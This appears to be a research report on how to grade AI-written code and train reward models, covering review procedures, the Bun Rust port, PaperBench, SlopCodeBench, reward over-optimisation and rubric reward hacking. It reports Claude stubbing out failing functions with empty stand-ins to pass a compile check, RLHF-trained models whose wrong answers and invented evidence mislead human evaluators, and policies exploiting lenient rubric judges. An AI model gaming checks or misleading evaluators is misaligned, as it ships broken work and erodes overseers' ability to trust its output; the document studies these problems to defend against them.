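This pattern is a problem for anyone who wants a judge model to supplement tests. Tests already check whether code works, so the judge should assess the readability and fit that they miss, but this is where its judgements differ from developers'. An explicit rubric that scores clarity separately might help, though the experiment did not test one, and newer judges may do better. The developers were also making quick choices about short pieces of code while trying to get on with their work, so their choices can't stand in for a maintainer's review of a 100-line change.

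### A procedure for grading a set of changes

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these studies. Developers can use it to judge how good a policy's code changes are, or whether an automatic reward is reliable.

1. **Prepare the repository.** Restore it to its state before the fix and remove everything that would let the agent look the fix up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes doing this by deleting the later commit history and cutting off network access.

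2. **Test the tests.** Ask engineers to write a few correct solutions without seeing the original, and some that are deliberately incomplete. If a correct one fails, the tests or the request need repair. If an incomplete one passes, the tests cover too little. Running only the original fix can't reveal either fault, because its authors wrote the tests to fit it.

3. **Run the automatic checks.** Record test results, style warnings and security warnings separately for each change, so that a later reader can see which of them a maintainer's verdict reflects.

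4. **Assemble the set for review.** Include the AI changes that passed and a sample of those that failed. Add known-good human changes of similar size, and known-bad ones, such as early versions that a project sent back with serious objections. Remove signs of authorship, and don't let a maintainer see two solutions to one issue close together.

5. **Collect verdicts with reasons.** Ask each maintainer to accept the change or request revisions, name the most serious problem, and say how close the change is to being acceptable. Give a second maintainer a share of the changes, and quietly repeat a few, to separate differences of opinion from inconsistency.

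6. **Correct the acceptance rate.** Estimate *s* from the known-good changes and *f* from the known-bad ones, then apply the formula above. Suppose maintainers accept 120 of 300 AI changes, 70 of 100 good controls and 10 of 100 bad ones. The corrected share is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 50%, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 63%. At an hour per review, these 500 reviews would use 5% of a 10,000-hour budget.

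7. **Allow a revision.** Return some of the rejected changes to the agent with the maintainer's comments and have the same maintainer look again. This measures what METR's single attempt left out.

8. **Publish the audit.** In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for the audit's results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

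A developer can then use the graded set to choose a reward. For each candidate, such as a rubric or a reward model, the developer counts how often it scores an accepted change above a rejected one for similar tasks. The count uses only changes that passed the tests, because most failed changes are easy to recognise as bad and including them would make almost any candidate look good.

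## Grading a whole codebase

A maintainer who reviews a change judges it against an existing design. When an agent has written the whole program, the grader has to judge the design too, and much of the design's quality depends on how the files relate to each other.

### What exists only across files

Suppose a program takes orders in one file, issues refunds in another and calculates monthly totals in a third, and each file has its own function for rounding money. All three functions may be correct and easy to read, but if the rounding rules change, a programmer has to find and update all three. If they miss the one in the refunds file, the monthly totals won't match the refunds.

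Inconsistency causes similar trouble. One part of a program may signal failure by returning an empty value and another by raising an error. Either convention works, but a programmer who uses both parts has to remember which is which. Structure also matters, because if the code that calculates prices also reads the database and lays out the web page, nobody can safely change one of these without studying the others.

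Software can find copied code and map which files depend on which, but it is much less help in judging whether the program's division into parts suits the changes people will want later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to search Python files, but later requests add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent could scatter assumptions about Python throughout the first version and still pass every test. The code might even be shorter than a version with a separate component for each language. The problem would become obvious only when the agent had to add JavaScript and C++.

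A developer can grade a codebase by running an existing test suite, checking the code against a tree of expert criteria, asking someone to extend the program, or following what happens to the code over months.

### An existing test suite: the Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

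About 64 instances of Claude worked at once. One wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once the whole suite passed on six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. He says he also checked by hand that the tests were running.

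This is strong evidence that the new program does what the old one did in the situations the tests cover. But Bun had an unusual advantage, because the old program and its tests already defined the correct behaviour. A developer who asks for a new program has to supply that definition.

Even this suite missed at least 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so a live-reloading feature worked in the debugging version but broke for some users. In another, a placeholder value cut the maximum number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A comment beside the value marked it as a placeholder, so anyone who read that line would probably have noticed the problem.

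Nobody could have read every line in the time available. At 400 lines an hour, reading the million or so lines that the port added would take over 2,500 hours. Sumner read many parts of the two versions side by side, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between them.

The tests also couldn't show whether the code was well organised. Sumner kept the old design so that his team would recognise it, and his evidence that they can maintain the new code is their own impression. At the time of writing, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines were in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully guarantee correct use of memory. He plans to reduce that number, but no behavioural test would fail if it stayed the same.

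An agent can exploit a mechanical check. Midway through the port, the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and Sumner asked Claude to make it compile. Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which do compile. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Nobody was training the model on compiler errors at the time, but if a developer had been, training would have reinforced the trick.

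The finished program seems to work well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool. But on 19 July, Willison noted that the new Bun had still been released only through its preview channel.

### A tree of criteria: PaperBench

For a new program, experts can write down what the finished work must do. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 machine-learning papers. An agent received a paper and had to write a codebase that reproduced its experiments, without using the authors' code. The graders then ran the codebase on a fresh machine, which made it easier to tell reproduced results from ones the agent had typed in.

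The team wrote a tree-shaped rubric for each paper with one of the paper's authors. The top of the tree was the whole replication, its branches were the main contributions, and the team divided these further until an expert could check each criterion in an estimated 15 minutes or less. These final criteria covered whether the agent had written the right code, whether the code had run, and whether the results matched the paper. The 20 trees had 8,316 final criteria, or about 416 per paper.

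The score at each branching point is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a tree has two branches, experiments with a weight of 3 and documentation with a weight of 1, documentation can supply at most 25% of the total score, however many criteria it has. This prevents minor points from outweighing the experiments, as they could in a flat rubric.

The tree for each paper took several weeks to write. If each took 120 hours of expert work, 10,000 hours would be enough for 83 trees. Grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours, and would take 104 if every criterion needed the full 15 minutes.

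Starace and colleagues therefore used a judge model. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading cost about $66 per attempt. Measured against expert grades, its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. With hundreds of criteria, random mistakes would largely cancel out in the total, but consistent leniency towards code that merely looks right would inflate it.

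A cheaper version, which cost about $10, graded only whether the code appeared correct, without running it. Its scores for OpenAI's o1 model had a correlation of only 0.48 with the full scores, so it was a poor substitute for the full version.

PaperBench's criteria can't detect most of the faults that exist only across files. A repository could meet every criterion and still contain three copies of every function. PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree and assumes that an attempt that satisfies every criterion below a point also satisfies that point. This is reasonable for reproducing a list of experiments, but good components do not always make a well-organised program. The judge also considered each criterion separately and, for submissions too long for it to read in full, was given only the ten most relevant files. An expert could add a criterion about duplication, but the judge would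 need different access to the code to apply it.

### Asking for the next feature

SlopCodeBench measures how easy code is to change by having agents repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its earlier code, but not the tests or any record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with it in later stages.

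None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested passed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This measure includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages if only the tests for newly requested features count. Newer models may do better.

The researchers also measured the code itself. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Erosion" is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

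$$m(f)=C(f)\sqrt{L(f)},\qquad \text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,C(f)>10}m(f)}{\sum_{f}m(f)}$$

Here *C(f)* is the number of independent paths through function *f*, and *L(f)* is its number of lines. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 200. If the program's other ten functions each have 4 paths, 25 lines and a complexity of 20, erosion is 200/400, or 50%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared function would have been enough.

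| | Agents' code | 473 public Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest, because no human programmers were given the same 36 problems. A step is a whole new feature for the agents, but for the public projects it is the interval between two randomly chosen commits. The public projects were also mostly established programs, while the agents were starting new ones.

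It is also uncertain whether low erosion makes code easier to extend. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If cleaner code were easier to extend, the model should have passed more stages, but the share it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The results for the ordinary prompt came from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the fall, and the extra instructions may have distracted the model from the task. Still, a developer should be cautious about rewarding these measures directly, because a policy could reduce the erosion in the worked example to zero by cutting the large function into four arbitrary pieces with 5 paths each.

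A more direct measure is whether the next change succeeds, but it needs a control. Agents passed the tests of basic functions less often towards the end of a problem, with the rate falling from 64.6% to 35.5%. Poor early code may have caused this, or the later requests may have been harder. To find out, researchers could give the same later request to an agent working from a well-designed version of the program.

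People may also find the code easier to extend than agents do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI assistance. The experiment found no maintainability penalty. This doesn't contradict SlopCodeBench, because a person had helped write the original code in the experiment.

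### What happens after the merge

If agents write poor code, programmers might replace it soon after it enters a project. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. They wanted to know why some earlier studies found that agents' code lasts longer than people's and others found the opposite.

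Such studies usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent-written and human-written lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means that the agents' lines last longer. In the team's earlier study of the same lines, the result depended on what they counted:

| How the researchers counted lines | Agents' lines changed | People's lines changed | Hazard ratio within projects |
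|---|---|---|---|
| No copied or generated files, each pull request counts once | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.83 |
| No copied or generated files, each line counts once | 23.4% | 30.1% | 0.91 |
| All files, each line counts once | 23.3% | 50.3% | 0.92 |

The percentages in the last row make agents' code seem to last much longer because about a third of the people's lines were in third-party or automatically generated files, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Replacing such a file changes all of its lines at once. The hazard ratio hardly changed because it compares code within the same project. Only the ratio in the first row was statistically significant.

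The new study varied nine such choices in 88 analyses. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines in the same project, so the lines are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

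Even a reliable survival rate is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Programmers change good code to add features, and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it or they are afraid to change it. Knowing the reason for each change would help, but simple methods of finding it can give very misleading results. In the earlier study, one version of a keyword search looked for "auth" as a sign of security work. It matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which helped make agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance than people's.

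### More code than people can review

Developers learn less about quality from code's later history if nobody examines the code as it enters a project. He and colleagues studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its merged pull requests per engineer. They had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

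The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares are also measured from early 2025, the company had about nine times as many pull requests that no person had reviewed (32% of 3.1, compared with 11% of 1). By the same calculation, the number with human-written comments still rose by about two-thirds.

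The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the researchers point out that this measure misses defects and poor maintainability. It would also be slow to reveal duplicated code, such as three copies of a rounding function.

One company with an unusually large AI budget can't represent the industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI developers' open repositories and found less change. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so that the busiest didn't dominate. But the rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who showed the strongest signs of automation.

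Reviewers also use AI. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Merge decisions used as preference labels would therefore partly reflect AI output.

### Which results could become a reward

A training run needs results for thousands of attempts before the policy has changed much. The costs here are as published, and current models may cost more or less.

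| Method | Delay | Cost per codebase | How a policy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Minutes to hours | Computing time | Handle only the tested cases |
| Tree of criteria | Weeks to write, then a short wait | About $66 for the judge | Meet the list with code nobody can maintain |
| Repeated extension | About 30 minutes for five stages | About $7.50 with GPT-5.5 | Suit the agent that extends it, not people |
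| Later history | Months | Tracking and waiting | Write code that nobody wants to touch |

How long merged code survives unchanged is unsuitable as a direct reward because the differences between agents' and people's code took months to develop. In the first 14 days after a merge, lines written by agents and by people changed at almost the same rate (hazard ratio 1.01), so shortening the wait would remove most of the signal. A developer could still use survival to check a faster measure afterwards.

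Trees of criteria could supplement tests where a judge can run the program, but grading with them is expensive. For one pass through 1,000 requests, with eight attempts at each, PaperBench's judge would cost $528,000, not including the cost of having people write the trees. Five stages of SlopCodeBench would cost about $60,000 for the same number of attempts.

Repeated extension seems the most promising addition to tests, because it rewards code that is easy to extend, which tests of a finished program miss, and it takes minutes instead of months. The policy would write eight versions of a program, and a separate agent would try to add the same feature to each. That agent should stay fixed during training, because if the policy extended its own code, a higher reward could mean that it had become better at working with bad code. Several extension attempts per program would reduce the effect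 of luck.

A policy rewarded this way might learn to fill programs with unnecessary options in case a later request needed them. To discourage this, the developer could keep the requests secret and include some that remove a feature or change a basic assumption. The fixed agent may also cope easily with code that people find confusing, so human experts still have to check the results.

PaperBench and SlopCodeBench tested existing models, and the survival study followed code in public projects. None of the three trained a policy on its measures, so they can't show what a policy would learn from them.

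### A grading plan for 20,000 lines

An expert reading 400 lines an hour would take about 50 hours to read a 20,000-line program once. The following plan takes an estimated 15 hours per program, after an estimated 24 hours of preparation for each request. It assumes the program has 100 files of 200 lines each.

| Part | Preparation per request | Work per program |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 16 hours | 1 hour |
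| Sampled expert reading | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| One extension task | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 24 hours | 15 hours |

Experts spend 16 hours writing hidden tests that use the program only from outside, so that a good but unexpected design can still pass. For each program, an expert then spends an hour examining the failures and looking for code that recognises test cases.

The expert spends an hour on the program's overall structure and another following two features through every file they use. Software then lists the duplicated code and the most complicated functions, and the expert spends an hour on the worst of these. The remaining five hours are enough to read ten files chosen at random. If a bad habit affects 20 of the 100 files, the sample will include at least one of them 90% of the time. If only one file is faulty, the sample will include it only 10% of the time, so the sample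 is useful for judging general habits but not for finding rare bugs.

**Extension.** Before seeing any of the programs, the experts choose a feature that the original request didn't mention, write tests for it, and try it on a sample program. A developer who has never seen the code then gets up to five hours to add the feature, and another expert spends an hour reviewing the change. They record the time taken, the number of files changed and any old tests that now fail.

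The results might look like this for two invented programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 97% | 99% |
| Sampled files with a serious fault | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Extension | Finished in 2 hours | Unfinished after 5 hours |

Tests alone would favour B. If A's failures are minor, the other two results favour A, though neither is conclusive by itself. With samples of ten, the true share of faulty files could be anywhere from under 1% to 45% for A and from 19% to 81% for B. The developer who extended B may also simply work more slowly. Because both results favour A, they make a stronger case together than either does alone. In a closer case, a second developer should repeat the extension.

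Grading ten programs for one request this way takes 174 hours, compared with 500 for reading them all in full. That is still far too slow to reward every attempt during training, but it is fast enough to check an automatic reward. Grading fifty programs, ten for each of five requests, would take 870 hours, or just under 9% of a 10,000-hour budget. The developer could then test an automatic reward on 225 pairs of programs written for the same request, as with single code changes.

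## Checking what the trained model has learned to optimise

A reward that ranks graded outputs well may rank new outputs poorly once training has changed what the policy writes, so the developer has to check the trained model as well as the reward.

### Quality rises, then falls

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher reward means lower true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy reaches this stage. Asking people to judge the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used scores from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against the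 smaller models while tracking its scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

The smaller model's score kept rising. True quality rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results well:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

*R* is the gain in true quality, and *d*, the square root of the KL term, is the policy's distance from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). The gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. It returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak, where the policy is no better than before training.

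The fall tells us something about the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward were true quality plus random error that had nothing to do with quality. If both followed a normal distribution, the share of any rise in reward that was real would be

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

If the reward model's errors had the same variance as true quality, half of each gain in its score would be real. Training would be inefficient but would never make the policy worse. Quality would fall only if random errors took unusually extreme values, or if there were errors the policy could learn to exploit, such as a type of output that the reward model always overrates. Defects that most labellers miss are therefore more dangerous than random labelling mistakes.

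More labels raised true quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than guessing. By the earlier estimates, 10,000 hours would yield 7,200 comparisons of reports but only 100 of codebases. The labels in this experiment also contained no random errors, so people would probably have to provide more labels to get the same results.

At any given distance from the starting point, true quality was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. A correction for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

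### When training misleads the evaluators

When a policy exploits a reward model, people may still recognise its outputs as bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

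The researchers used two reward models to train the question-answering model. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

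| Task and reward | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs had become more convincing. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

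Evaluators tried at least as hard when they checked the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's invented evidence was more plausible, and its arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

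The reward probably caused this. In a control where the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong.

The experiment resembles the evaluation of long outputs in that an evaluator reading 240 words a minute could read only about a fifth of the passage in the three minutes allowed. But the rewards were weak. Two simple tests are a poor measure of a program, and a reward model trained on general chat has little information about what a particular passage says. The models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and the programming result comes from only ten evaluators. The experiment also didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know whether giving evaluators an hour would have removed the effect.

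Developers can't easily replace careful reviewers with a detector. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe had recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

Later work on rubrics confirms part of this result. When newer models answered open questions, rewards rose while stricter measures of quality fell. But language models did the strict judging, so these studies can't confirm that people become worse evaluators.

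### Credit that stronger judges reject

The most detailed of these studies is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but training did not use its grades. Before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge matched it on 92% in both.

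The researchers looked at what the policy had just learned, using a measure they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_{k} w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the policy has gained credit for criteria worth 20 points since the last check, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low.

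With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel thought the policy didn't deserve most of the new credit it was getting. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak judge, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

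Across all four main runs, the training judges gave 53,447 such credits, which fell into three types. The earlier question about sodium bicarbonate can illustrate them:

- The answer meets only part of a criterion (36.0% of cases). The criterion asks for a dose and a period, and the judge accepts the dose alone.
- The judge reads something into the answer that it doesn't state (34.6%). The criterion asks why the first dose is only partial, and the judge infers the reason from the dose.
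- The judge matches the topic but not the claim (29.4%). The criterion asks for the risks of rapid correction, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. More precise criteria might therefore help with either judge. Language models described and sorted the mistakes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

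The panel's authority also has limits. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and scientific experts, the panel members' agreement with the experts, measured by F1 averaged over passes and fails, was between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, no worse than the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak judge scored only a few points lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, but training against it had much worse results. A developer who compared the two judges by their average accuracy on a fixed set of answers would have seen little difference between them.

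Results on HealthBench, an external test in which GPT-4.1 applies physicians' criteria, support the panel's verdict on the weak judge. The policy trained with that judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 31.6% at step 450. The weak judge's own scores did not indicate that training should have stopped.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability that the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. When training works, the policy increasingly answers as though it had seen the rubric, so this probability rises relative to the probability with the rubric. In the weak-judge runs, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's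 score.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge solved only part of the problem. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings show what had changed:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
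|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

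Answers that met more of the "contains" criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The additional false claims are still worse for a reader who acts on even one of them.

The judges without a rubric still had instructions, which favoured the original model. They had to rate factual correctness by counting errors, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects how the researchers defined quality. Practising doctors choosing between the answers without these instructions would have given more independent evidence.

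The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding errors and unwanted content. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, and judges without it preferred the original model 57% of the time. The milder conflict fits the researchers' explanation, although the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways. Each main result comes from a single training run, and no answer could exceed 2,000 tokens.

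### Rewarding different criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of a fixed rubric's criteria at every training step to make the rubric harder to exploit. It scores all 16 answers to a question against the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.

One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stricter judge on other benchmarks. In ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stricter judge on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% late in training. When half of the grading criteria were removed at each step, the late average was 57.4%. On the hard version of HealthBench, the late average was 30.1% with criteria removed and 28.2% in ordinary training. Removing related criteria together worked better than removing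 them independently, because a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can otherwise keep rewarding the same trick.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a model ten points better than the late dropout models. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop. Each condition had only one run, and in the smallest model's medical run, removing half of the criteria made no difference.

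### Blaming the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage was the share of HealthBench's detailed criteria that the answers met. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, scored both.

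Coverage rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while appropriateness fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

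Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria. Suppose a rubric has three criteria about urgent care and three about care at home, all with equal weight. If an answer misses only the urgent-care criterion of advising the patient to go to hospital, it scores 5/6 when the criteria are summed but 3/6 when they are grouped. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to essential criteria in tasks with images.

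| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| Criteria added up | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Criteria added up, different weights | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7% | 34.9% |
| ProRubric | 36.8% | 35.0% |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing only how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But even ProRubric recovered only 38%, so adding up criteria is one cause among several. The simplest alternative, letting the judge read all the criteria and give one score, did as well as ProRubric in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that method best.

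These results are compatible with the explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues, that rubrics omit important faults, since a reward can have both weaknesses.

The pattern also depends on the subject. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers can't explain this exception, which matters to anyone training a model to write reports.

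### Comparing the remedies

The studies used different models and measures, so the figures in one row say nothing about those in another.

| Remedy | Measure and judge | Without it | With it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | 27.7% | 31.6% | 21.4% before training |
| Rubric Dropout | ResearchQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 67.5% at the peak without it |
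| ProRubric | Appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.0% | 36.8% | 54.1% before training |

A language model made the final judgement in every row, although people wrote the criteria for the first and third. If these models share a preference with the training judges, the remedies could look more effective than they are. Nobody has yet combined the three remedies, but they act on different parts of the reward and seem compatible.

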